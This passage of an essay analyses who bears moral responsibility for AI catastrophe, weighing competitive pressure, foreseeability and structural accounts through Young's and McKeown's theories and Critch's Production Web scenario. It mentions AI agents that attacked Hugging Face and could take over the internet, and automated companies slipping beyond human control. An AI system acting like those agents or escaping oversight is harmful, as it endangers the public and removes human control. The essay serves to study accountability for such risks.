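Competitive pressure is a weak excuse for a company that refuses to delay for a few weeks, and a much stronger one for a company that refuses to stop for a year while the others continue. It is no excuse for refusing to support rules that would slow everyone down.

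### How companies contribute to the pressure they cite

In both tables, the pressure on each firm comes from the other firm's racing, so a company that uses competition as an excuse is also part of its rivals' excuse. Amodei accepts a version of this in his November essay, where he argues for a "race to the top" in which careful companies make others adopt better practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. But Amodei (2026) also admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic thereby induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices,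 which is a bad trade if those practices are still inadequate.

Talking about a race can also help to create one, as Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues about the rivalry between the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). If American companies keep telling their government that China is racing, the government has a reason to remove restrictions. Chinese officials who see this then have a reason to speed up, which could make the original claim true even if it was exaggerated.

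This can explain where some of the pressure comes from without showing that it is imaginary. The best evidence that it is real is what developers have given up by holding back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has a motive to exaggerate the sacrifice. Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable, because a false statement there carries legal risk. In it, the company warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents. There is also some evidence that rivals don't wait. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was putting off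 its own training run.

Governments have added to the pressure when they could have reduced it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support after Amodei's September essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. A company can't fine its rivals or negotiate with China, so it can fairly blame governments for leaving the incentives unchanged, provided it has honestly asked for them to be changed. But a government can't use the same excuse about the firms under its own authority, because it could change their incentives by law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international agreement.

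### What somebody ought to have foreseen

According to Thompson, ignorance excuses someone only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A laboratory that avoided testing a model because it didn't want to know the result would be deliberately ignorant. Negligence is harder to judge, since hardly anyone foresees the exact course of a disaster. For Thompson, it is enough that an oil executive should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable, for example because drilling crews had strong incentives to finish quickly. He need not have foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. Some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. Thompson would also set the standard of care partly by how much the outcome matters to society.

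By this standard, the developers in most agentless stories have a poor case, because it is easy to foresee that some firms in a race will test too little or trust their software too much. Citing competitive pressure can even undermine a claim of ignorance. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its policy that in a race the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it could hardly say later that nobody had foreseen this.

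A defender of agentless stories can go further and argue that people who read them have been warned and cannot later claim ignorance. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues all describe a kind of failure, its causes, and some early signs. Suppose that in 2030 the directors of an automated company can no longer tell what its software is doing. A director who had read Critch could not claim that the danger never occurred to her. If this is right, a story without a villain can make it easier to blame people for what they do after reading it.

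One objection is that such a forecast is too vague to be a warning, because a director can't learn from it which product is dangerous or when to stop. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious problem even for much more precise warnings. The company had decided in advance which biological capabilities would require stricter safeguards, but its models could pass most of the quick tests and this still didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold it defined itself, it will struggle even more to tell whether humanity has begun to lose control of the economy.

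There are also so many AI catastrophe stories that almost any disaster will resemble one of them. Afterward, people will remember the author who was right and forget the others, and the danger will look more obvious than it was. Some of the stories give readers little idea of what to do, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they know of no plausible plan. A reader could learn of a danger from such a story without learning of any sufficient precaution against it.

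These objections limit what a vague warning can require, but it still requires something. If a resident tells the caretaker that something is wrong with the stairs, the caretaker needn't close the building, but he does have to look at them. Similarly, someone who runs an AI company and has read about gradual loss of control may have no duty to shut the company down. She can still be expected to find out how much her directors understand about the decisions they approve, to keep the power to reverse those decisions, and to decide beforehand what would make her stop. If she does none of this, the story's vagueness is a poor defence, because a little investigation would have made the warning more specific.

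More specific warnings can require more of the companies that hear them. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it. This is close to Thompson's standard, since the other companies had now seen a mistake of that kind. Amodei may be wrong about the timing, but if such a swarm escapes in 2027, the company that built it will not be able to claim that nobody had thought of such a thing.

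Blame also depends on who received the warning. It would be harsh to blame a minister for not having read a long post on an internet forum, even if her advisers should have. "Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, addressed its request to the US government by name, and newspapers around the world reported it. An official who did not act on it could still argue that he had considered the warning and reasonably disbelieved it, but he would then have to defend his reasons, which someone who had never heard of the danger would not have to do.

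## The charge that structural accounts of AI risk excuse developers

Developers excuse themselves by citing competition or ignorance. Some critics think that people who write about AI risk also excuse developers, often unintentionally, by the way they describe how a catastrophe would happen. Some of these critics blame the word "accident", others the word "structural", and others any talk of human extinction.

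The charge could mean that a structural explanation implies innocence, so anyone who accepts it must stop blaming the developers. Or it could mean only that people use such explanations to suggest innocence, whether or not it follows. Suppose a visitor is injured on dark stairs, and the caretaker says he has forty buildings to look after. This may be true, and may even be the main reason nobody replaced the bulb for a month. It doesn't follow that he did nothing wrong, since he knew about the light and the job takes five minutes. But he may mention the forty buildings in the hope that the visitor will drop her complaint.

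### "Accident" and "structural"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as bad.) Krueger, an AI researcher, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to outsiders, as he would with any technology of this kind if it were unregulated. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology, though they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also rejects calling it misuse, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

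He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In his account, incentives explain why so many people take the gamble, but he still calls it negligent.

In the comments under Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took "accident", the term Krueger rejected, to imply more blame for developers than "structural", the term Krueger preferred. When a product fails, Shah wrote, "accident" makes people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. "Structural" suggested to him that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

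Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but he still thought it was often the better description of reality. He also thought that if the term were dropped, people might conclude that developers only need to be more careful. After a disaster, they would demand better testing but leave in place the incentives that led companies to test too little.

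Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, couldn't see why "accident" should absolve anybody. If a driver shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes into a store, people would call it an accident and still blame him. Byrnes used the word for any outcome that the people who switched on the system didn't want. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that people who use the word often treat the result as unforeseeable. He also objected that Byrnes's definition assumes a single program that somebody switches on, which excludes many possible disasters. It would exclude the Production Web, for instance, in which thousands of companies install software over several years.

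Byrnes asked whether Krueger meant that "accident" puts all the blame on whoever wrote or approved the code, and none on the officials who failed to regulate it or the people who published the algorithms. Krueger didn't respond to this, but it is a good argument for structural descriptions, since they include the officials and publishers. The risk is that blaming more people will make the person who approved the code look less guilty, when that person is just as responsible as before, in the same way that the mayor's first assassin is no less responsible because there was a second.

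The participants in this exchange disagreed about what listeners infer from two words, and their evidence was mostly how the words sounded to them. Byrnes eventually wondered whether the difference was a matter of regional dialect, which only studies of readers could settle. None of them claimed that a structural explanation implies innocence, and Krueger's own post is a counterexample to that idea.

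### Decoys

Sociologists and communication researchers make a more sweeping criticism. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that much criticism of the AI industry ends up helping it. The paper calls the topics that attract such criticism *decoys*. While critics argue about a decoy, a small network of executives, investors and politicians keeps making deals that give it control of chips, data centres, energy and capital. Some people who believe they are challenging the industry create decoys without meaning to.

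The paper describes five decoys: the question of what AI really is, the belief that its progress is inevitable, the debate about which jobs it will disrupt, concern about its safety, and the kind of regulation the industry itself requests. Inevitability and safety are the most relevant to agentless stories.

People who think the future is settled will see a risky business decision as necessary and see little point in opposing it. Investors who expect AI to take over also supply the money that helps it do so. Vertesi and colleagues include talk of a race between great powers in this decoy, and they are suspicious even of the competition between companies. The leading firms do compete, but they also invest in one another, sell one another computing power and share an interest in a stable market. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are partners as well as rivals. The language of competition also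 helps managers make their employees work faster and helps drive up market values. If this is right, the firms and their investors partly arrange the competitive pressure themselves, and they could arrange it differently.

An agentless story can encourage this belief in inevitability, particularly if the same disaster happens in every version. But Critch told his versions to find a place to intervene, while an executive who says that AI is coming whatever anyone does is usually asking for money or permission. The same prediction can support opposite requests, so one has to look at what the speaker wants the audience to do.

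The criticism of AI safety is that executives treat the danger of extinction as a reason to trust them with the technology. This lets the people with the most to gain from AI and, Vertesi and colleagues think, the least to lose decide how to reduce the danger.

After making these charges, they recommend taking aim at "the network and market-making enterprise, instead of at individual players", because removing one member of the network does not stop the rest, who can move money, labour and data elsewhere. They also do not think chief executives are the right people to hold to account, since boards, finance chiefs and investors limit what a chief executive can do. Some founders, though, keep more control through shares with extra votes. The remedies they mention include stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and closing tax loopholes. They think the European Union's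 Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the most powerful technology companies deal with others, is better aimed than its AI Act, which regulates AI as a product and often leaves companies to assess their own risks.

Like Critch's, this structural explanation describes a process that survives the loss of any one participant. The main difference is that pressures drive Critch's process, while Vertesi and colleagues describe people who build the network and profit from it. Even so, their account offers some of the comfort that the complaint objects to, since a chief executive who released a dangerous system could quote their passage about boards and investors in her own defence.

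The paper interprets examples and earlier research, but it doesn't test whether attention to safety has reduced attention to other issues, such as antitrust. It is also hard to know what evidence would count against its argument, since companies can be accused of protecting their profits when they oppose regulation and of using a decoy when they ask for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers. Licences can protect established firms from newcomers, but the agency could also have refused OpenAI a licence.

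*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues more narrowly that AI executives use such talk to play up a future harm and make present ones look small. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with the American tobacco companies, whose executives met in a New York hotel in December 1953 and agreed to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law that addressed discrimination and deepfakes, AI executives began to warn of extinction. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating their words, and within months she was pushing to weaken the law.

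This order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit a simpler one, that ChatGPT had just alarmed many people, including some executives. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the subject worked than followed a plan, and he doesn't claim to have found one.

His main examples of what they exploit are *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which machines are the villains. Such stories suit a company that wants to say only the makers of these systems can control them. A story without a villain suits it much less. In "Gradual Disempowerment", obedient AI systems are not enough to save humanity, so a company's control over its own products is no reason to leave the problem to the company.

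### Kemp's agents of doom

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, argues in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that responsibility is concentrated for every catastrophic hazard that humans create. He calls the powerful producers of these hazards the "Agents of Doom" and says they have also played a leading part in preventing societies from responding.

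Most of his evidence concerns fossil fuels. Ten countries account for over three quarters of all national emissions to date. The richest 1% of people emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity, and the richest 10% produced 52% of emissions between 1990 and 2015. These figures are better evidence of inequality than of a small group of culprits, since the richest tenth of the world includes more than half a billion people.

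Kemp's evidence about the industry's conduct is stronger. Fossil-fuel companies suppressed their own climate research, paid scientists to cast doubt on other climate research, and set up fake community groups. From the 1980s onwards, Exxon used a trade association to coordinate the industry's resistance to international climate policy. Kemp adds that ExxonMobil and others promoted the idea that "we are all to blame" as part of a deliberate strategy to shift responsibility to consumers.

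Of the critics discussed here, this one has the best evidence that companies use an explanation to make themselves look innocent. But that explanation is collective blame, not structure. An economist who attributes emissions to cheap petrol and the lack of a carbon tax isn't blaming every motorist, and she is pointing to something ExxonMobil lobbied about. If anything, a structural explanation like hers makes the lobbying easier to notice.

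Kemp has since applied the idea to AI. In the Burlington Gazette interview *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he attributes nuclear weapons, climate change and AI to "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups", and denies that they come from humanity as a whole or from human nature. This is plausible for AI in that few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But a company can be one of very few and still be replaceable, as each of the five laboratories was. To show that AI companies resemble Exxon, Kemp would need comparable evidence that they concealed what they knew and obstructed attempts to control the danger, but his chapter has very little on AI.

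Concentration makes a joint solution more feasible, since five laboratories can negotiate more easily than five thousand. Kemp similarly calls concentrated responsibility a source of hope, because it makes the problem easier to target.

Kemp also rejects the common description of climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting emissions improves health and saves money at home, so a country gains by acting even if others don't. If the same were true of AI, competition would not excuse developers. Kemp says that avoiding rapid AI development would also reduce surveillance and disinformation, but those benefits go mainly to the public, while the company that holds back loses the revenue. He also acknowledges that ecological risks are unusual in how much one gains by reducing them.

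The same chapter contains an extinction story without a villain. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because machine learning "algorithms" have used more energy than anyone expected. A hurricane hits New York, and NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This inflames international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the spraying stops. Temperatures shoot up, a modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory, and the last human dies near Dunedin in New Zealand. The story describes no actions by oil or AI companies, although someone must have been running the algorithms.

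A few pages later, Kemp blames the fossil-fuel industry by name. This doesn't contradict his story about how several disasters combine, because the story leaves open who caused each one. But anyone who read only the story would not learn that the industry had done anything wrong. Even an author who is keen to name culprits can therefore make the omission that critics worry about.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a related criticism of existential risk studies as a whole, objecting that researchers in the field often speak of humanity in general while the field's dominant approach fits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk. The first half of this objection could also be made against Christiano's shifting "we", but it is not obvious that the second half could.

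Of these critics, Krueger and Shah were arguing about labels, Vertesi and her co-authors about the industry and its critics, Kayser-Bril about corporate publicity, and Kemp mostly about fossil fuels. None of them was targeting the agentless stories of Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues. Their arguments lend some support to the complaint about those stories, but none establishes it.

### What a villain does to the story

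The first defence of agentless stories is that they may be true. If several companies and governments jointly cause a catastrophe, an author who adds a villain gets the cause wrong, and probably the remedy too. In the invented industry of ten companies, readers who blamed a single villain might shut down one company and leave the other nine to automate. Krueger worried that people would make a similar mistake by asking each developer to be careful while ignoring the shared causes of their carelessness.

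Stories with a villain can also give everyone else an excuse. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the AI companies were "locked in a race". According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, he added that Anthropic believes "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A company that regards its rivals as reckless can present its own racing as a public service. Vertesi and colleagues notice the same pattern in stories about the need for the "good guys" to build AI first. Agentless stories don't offer this excuse, because in them the process goes wrong even when most of the participants mean well, so on this point they excuse developers less than stories with villains do.

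Coxon combined a structural explanation with blame. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports him saying that neither was acting responsibly. This is further evidence that a structural explanation doesn't imply that developers are innocent, though it is poor evidence about ordinary readers, who haven't worked at either company.

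Blame may also make cooperation harder. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch (2023) argued that people were vilifying OpenAI too much. He thought this was partly because its products and public statements were so widely available, which made it an easier target than other laboratories. If the most forthright company gets the most abuse, others will learn to tell the public less about the danger.

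His other example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Critch had once found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful, even where he disagreed. It seemed to him that many AI safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun between roughly 2015 and 2020. By 2023 he thought LeCun's public opinions on AI had become much worse, and he blamed many of LeCun's opponents for lowering the quality of the discussion. He feared that the public would treat Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the same way, with similar results.

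The example of LeCun is weak because it rests on Critch's impressions of one man, who might have come to the same opinions if everyone had been polite. The argument about openness is better, since critics can only quote what a company publishes, and a company that publishes little escapes criticism. But there are ways to remove that advantage without treating the open company leniently. For example, a law could make every developer disclose the same information. Critch is also arguing mainly against hostility and lopsided criticism, and a legislator can question a company closely, and even penalise it, without vilifying anyone.

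Critch evidently agrees, because in the same post he called for US federal agencies to impose sanctions on Microsoft for deploying AI models recklessly. He wanted the company banned from training large models and from deploying AI models at scale. Yet he still thought a process like the Production Web was the most probable way for humanity to die out. He put the chance of extinction from the interactions of many AI systems, each obedient to its owner, at about 50%, and the chance from a single system out of control at 15–25%.

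The man who coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" also wanted regulators to put Microsoft out of the race, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that structural explanations imply innocence. His choice of company is more debatable, since Microsoft's best-known AI products at the time ran on models from OpenAI, which he was defending. The post also offers little help to readers of the original story, in which Microsoft doesn't appear.

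Structural explanations can also lead to demands on a whole industry. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* attributes much of the harm from AI to market incentives. With an AI assistant, a doctor might spend more time with each patient, or her managers might give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues. According to the essay, which happens will depend on incentives, not the technology. It calls for companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, for adequate taxes on their profits, for strong antitrust enforcement, and for a legal duty to consider people besides their majority shareholders.

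However, the same explanation leads the essay to reject other demands. It says that proposals to pause AI research overlook the larger social problems, and that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile when Chinese developers are giving capable models away. In this case a structural explanation does weaken the claim that developers should hold back voluntarily, while it strengthens the claim that the law should make them pay. A company could exploit this by citing the futility of pledges when asked for restraint, and then lobbying against the taxes.

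## Who could have acted: responsibility in proportion to power

An explanation based on market incentives can support demands for pledges, taxes or antitrust enforcement, which would require different people to do different things. Deciding who should do what requires a theory of responsibility for harms that many people produce together unintentionally. The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed the best-known such theory with homelessness and sweatshops in mind.

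### Sandy's search for a flat

Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her building in the city centre and plans to turn it into condominiums. She already thought the rent was too high, and her commute takes two buses each way and more than three hours a day, so she decides to look for somewhere closer to the mall. But flats she can afford are scarce, and landlords want more money up front than she has left after paying for what she needs to keep her job and bring up her children, so the family may end up homeless.

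Nobody in the story has to break the law or wish Sandy harm. The developer wants a return on the building, landlords charge what they can get and have bills to pay, and homeowners want their houses to keep their value. City officials try to balance affordable housing against economic growth. Sandy's predicament results from all of these people's actions together, and many other people are in the same position.

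In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) wrote that *structural injustice* exists when institutions and the people acting in them together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people abundant resources or power over those groups. Young thought this was a different kind of wrong from a crime or a repressive policy, because people can produce it by pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules.

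### Liability and social connection

Lawyers and moral philosophers usually assign responsibility by what Young calls the *liability model*. They look for somebody who caused the harm by acting voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. This works well for the caretaker who ignored the broken light. Under the same model, nobody is responsible for Sandy's homelessness, since no single landlord's rent or homeowner's vote caused it.

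Young didn't want to abandon liability. She thinks a factory manager who breaks labour law or hires thugs to beat workers should be punished like anyone else. But the clothing industry shows how little such punishment may achieve. At the time, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought some of its clothes through a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, and the contractor used many smaller factories, which also gave work to people at home. J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner near the bottom of such a chain can say, often truthfully, that paying more would bankrupt him, while the retailer at the top can say that it doesn't own the factory.

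Young proposed the *social connection model* for such cases. Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, including people who are not to blame. Punishing the factory manager therefore doesn't release the retailer or its customers from that responsibility. The model also applies to conduct that everybody regards as normal, such as spending more on advertising than on the people who make the clothes. People can fulfil the responsibility only by acting with others, because one shopper who boycotts a brand won't change conditions in its factories. Even the workers share the responsibility, since they know the conditions best, though they will need outside support where employers suppress unions.

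Young also had a practical reason for putting blame aside. People who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and when a harm is structural they can always find someone. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (Guljar, 2026) uses Young's term for this, "blame-switching". The company leaders in Hobbhahn's story do it after the catastrophe.

But Young didn't accept every plea of competitive pressure. She thought the governments of some poor countries could say with some justification that they had to compete for investment and couldn't afford enough inspectors, but that the United States had no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards on its own territory.

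### What each participant owes

In 2005 Young wrote that people with more power over an unjust process have more responsibility for changing it, and left the rest for later. Her fuller answer is in a book that she had not finished when she died in 2006. Martha Nussbaum wrote the foreword, as the review *Responsibility for Justice*, which has the same title as the book, mentions. In the book Young suggests that participants consider four things, which she calls *parameters*:

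- **Power:** how much influence they have over the process. A clothing brand can do more about a factory than a shopper can.
- **Privilege:** how much they benefit from it. Those who benefit most can usually also best afford to change.
- **Interest:** how much they would gain from a change. In the clothing industry, the workers would gain most.
- **Collective ability:** whether they already have an organisation through which to act together. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to require that staff clothing come from manufacturers who met certain labour standards. The same number of separate shoppers would have struggled to arrange this.

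These are meant as rough guidance. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, compares the resulting duty to a parent's duty to see that a child learns to swim. The parent can largely choose how and when, but that freedom is no excuse if the child grows up unable to swim. The Production Web also has a deadline, though nobody knows the date, so the freedom to choose when to act shrinks as the companies become more automated.

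Two of the parameters apply unusually in AI catastrophe stories. If everybody is going to die, everybody has the strongest possible interest in a change, so interest can't help decide who should do what. This is good in one respect, because even those who profit have a reason to want change. A clothing brand may profit from sweatshops for as long as they exist, but the owners of the Production Web would eventually run out of oxygen along with everyone else. "Relative disempowerment" is more like the clothing industry, because some owners might do well indefinitely.

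Using power to measure responsibility is a problem because people in these stories give their power away. Suppose a board stops supervising its automated chief executive. A year later the directors have less influence over the company, so by this measure they are less responsible than before. Gunnemyr raises, but does not answer, a similar question about a shareholder in a clothing company who sells all her shares. It would be absurd if directors could escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. To avoid this, one has to hold them responsible for having given up the power, which is a backward-looking form of responsibility.

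### Who decides, and who is exempt

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli reviewed Young's book in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They welcomed her attention to hardships that nobody can easily trace to deliberate wrongdoing, but objected that her model doesn't determine who owes what. In the AI case, a software company might have most of the power and half of the profits, while its customers have little of either but could join a consumer association. Young doesn't say how to weigh these against each other. If the company paid for an annual conference on the future of work and announced that it had done its share, nobody could use her four parameters to prove it wrong.

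Guljar defends the parameters as criteria for practical judgment and argues that this objection does not defeat the model, but admits that the model needs more work on institutions and procedures. Many duties are vague until somebody fixes them. Citizens have a duty to help pay for roads and hospitals, but they can't work out their shares by reflecting on justice, so a legislature has to set the tax rates. Similarly, the people with the most power over an AI race might first owe the others an institution that can assign the remaining duties. This answers the objection only where such an institution is feasible, and companies can argue for years about what it should look like.

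On Young's account, only participants in the process have the responsibility. Gunnemyr thinks this leaves out people who could easily help. He imagines a group who have nothing to do with child prostitution but could reduce it considerably. It seems that they should, just as a passer-by should rescue a drowning child. A government with no AI companies on its territory but a seat at an international negotiation is in a similar position. Gunnemyr also thinks that some participants are exempt because they have an excuse or a more important obligation. He suggests that participation matters mostly because participants tend to cause the injustice, benefit from it or be able to change it.

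### Nussbaum's free pass

Nussbaum agreed with much of Young's project but not with her view of the past. In the foreword, Nussbaum argued that people who ought to take on a task and don't are guilty of that failure once the time for it has passed. Young resists this conclusion, so her view seems to excuse people indefinitely. Under it, a minister who ignored automation every year until he retired would have had a duty to act each year, but would never be guilty of having failed to.

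Robert Goodin and Christian Barry also ask why anybody would take up a duty if they knew they would bear no guilt for neglecting it (as reported in Bulgan and Gentile 2024, *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*). They think Young's reasons for not blaming people for the past would count equally against giving them duties about the future.

A defender of Young could compare her idea of responsibility to the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. Similarly, the minister's responsibility might always concern what he can still do. This shows that Young's view is consistent, but Nussbaum could agree and still think it far too lenient on the minister.

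Young wrote that people shouldn't be blamed for the injustice they contribute to, but that others may criticise them for doing nothing about it, doing too little or doing something counterproductive. Her view therefore excuses the minister less than Nussbaum suggests. However, a minister who reads in the newspaper only that he can be criticised for wasting a year will probably feel much the same as one who reads that he culpably wasted it. If so, Young's approach loses the practical advantage of not making people defensive.

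Guljar would add *transformative sanctions*, penalties meant to disrupt an unjust structure rather than give wrongdoers what they deserve. A government could fine a software company for selling a product that no human can overrule, without showing that the company was wicked. Such fines would motivate companies, since a fine costs the same with or without a moral judgment. They would do less to motivate governments, because few institutions can fine a government.

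Probably the best reply is to concede Nussbaum's point, since doing so leaves the forward-looking duty unchanged. The couple who moved in after the accident on the dark stairs are not to blame for it, but if they vote against repairing the light and somebody else falls, they are partly to blame for the second fall. The concession matters more for human extinction than for sweatshops, because nobody would be left afterwards to hold an inquiry. If anybody is to answer for a missed chance, they have to do so while the process is still going on.

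### McKeown's three kinds

Young's model is weakest at separating the powerful from everybody else, and the political theorist Maeve McKeown has tried to correct this. Her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), which Bulgan and Gentile summarise, divides structural injustice into three kinds by what powerful agents could have done about it. It is *pure* if it arises from social processes and no powerful agent can remedy it. It is *avoidable* if powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, without deliberately perpetuating it. It is *deliberate* if they perpetuate it because they benefit.

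Sandy's homelessness could be a pure, avoidable or deliberate injustice, depending on facts that the original story leaves out. If the city has no money and no landlord owns more than a few flats, it may be pure. If the city could have built cheap housing but neglected to, it was avoidable. If a few large landlords kept housing scarce to raise rents, it was deliberate.

McKeown doesn't hold ordinary citizens morally responsible for structural injustice, though they have a political responsibility to act in solidarity with others. When the injustice is avoidable, powerful agents are at fault for not using their power to end it. When it is deliberate, they are also at fault for perpetuating it for their own advantage. So a company can be to blame even when it is part of a structure and under pressure from it.

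Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, praises the book but thinks this last category gives up what was distinctive about structural injustice. If powerful people intend the result, it looks like ordinary injustice between persons, carried out through a structure. He may be right about the name, but a theory that recognizes that one person can be trapped by the same structure another is exploiting is useful for deciding who could have acted.

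Bufacchi's other complaint, that McKeown relies heavily on intention without analysing it, causes more difficulty. He points to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between intending something and bringing it about as a known side effect. Suppose a company foresees that its software will leave its customers' directors unable to understand their own businesses. It doesn't want this, but it sells the software anyway because the profits are good. McKeown's definition of "deliberate" requires an intended outcome, so the company apparently belongs in the avoidable category with others that were merely slow to react.

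Bulgan and Gentile describe pure injustice as a case in which no *single* powerful agent can remedy the injustice, which overlooks agents who could remedy it only by acting together. In the invented industry of ten companies, any four could stop the web but fewer could not, so on a literal reading the injustice is pure and none of the ten is to blame. It seems more sensible to call it avoidable if the companies had a realistic way to reach an agreement, and pure if they did not.

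### The Production Web, role by role

The complaint about agentless stories assumes that some developers and states could have acted and knew enough to do so. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes one fictional catastrophe in enough detail to test this assumption. The analysis below applies McKeown's division to Critch's story. Its verdicts are inferences from the text, and neither McKeown nor Critch has made or endorsed them. Here, an actor "could have done" something if nothing in the story rules it out, whether or not it would have worked.

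| Role | What it could have done | What it could have known | When its chance closed | Excuse that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers behind the algorithm | Delay publication, or warn governments first | That companies would use it to automate management | When they published | Somebody else might soon have published it |
| Software vendors | Build in human approval for major decisions, or agree on limits with rivals | How customers used the software, and that nobody could read its objectives | Probably when customers' own software could upgrade it | Competition, if rivals sold it without limits |
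| Adopting firms and their boards | Keep managers who could overrule the software, and ask for common rules | That directors understood less and less of what their company did | Some time before the facilities became well defended | Competition, except for the first to adopt |
| Banks | Insist on a human who answers for each account, and report unusual payments | That automated companies were trading mostly with one another | When the companies left them (1a) or they automated themselves (1c) | The companies could go elsewhere |
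| Regulators | Demand records early, and tell legislators what they couldn't check | That they could no longer follow what the companies did | When the paper trail ended (1a) or a shutdown meant civil war (1c) | The law gave them too little to work with |
| States that loosened their rules | Keep the rules, or negotiate a common minimum | Why other countries were asking for reports | When their economies came to depend on the companies | Competition, mainly for small or poor countries |
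| Consumers | Vote, organise, or pay more to buy elsewhere | Little, apart from how cheap everything had become | When the companies supplied their basic needs | Ignorance, and having little influence alone |

On Young's definition, a systematic threat of domination is enough for injustice, and people come under that threat long before the drinking water runs out. At the beginning, when a few technology companies are selling the software to ordinary firms, it isn't obvious that there is an injustice, because goods get cheaper and the companies pay off their workers generously. Nobody seems to intend the injustice. If the technology companies are all in one or two large countries, their governments could have required human approval for major decisions, so the injustice is avoidable. If they are scattered over fifty countries, it may be closer to pure. Critch doesn't say where they are. He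 also doesn't say whether another research team was about to publish the same algorithm, so we can't tell how much time the researchers would have gained by waiting.

Version 1d has more precise timing. CoinMart can't take its free software back after releasing it on day 1, but a government that noticed on day 30 what developers were launching with it would have only five automated organisations to investigate. By day 60 there are dozens. CoinMart has little excuse for the release, because nothing in the story suggests that a rival was about to do the same. It might still plead ignorance, depending on what it had tested, but Critch mentions no tests.

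The order of events also matters for the firms that buy the software. In version 1a, companies without it begin to fall behind only once it is spreading through nearly every industry. The first firms to install it can't have been under that pressure, so they presumably did it for the extra profit. Even if they expected a race and wanted to be ready, fear of falling behind is a weaker excuse than having already fallen behind. Late adopters have a good excuse for automating, but that doesn't excuse their failure to ask for a rule that would apply to all firms.

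This middle stage is the hardest to classify. Probably no single vendor, firm or small state could have stopped the process by then, and whether several could have done so together depends on things like antitrust law, trust between governments and how long they had. Critch describes the companies' competition vividly but includes almost no attempts to cooperate, so readers can't tell whether cooperation failed or nobody tried. The injustice had already become pure if cooperation was impossible, but it was still avoidable if nobody tried, in which case the largest firms and states bear most of the blame.

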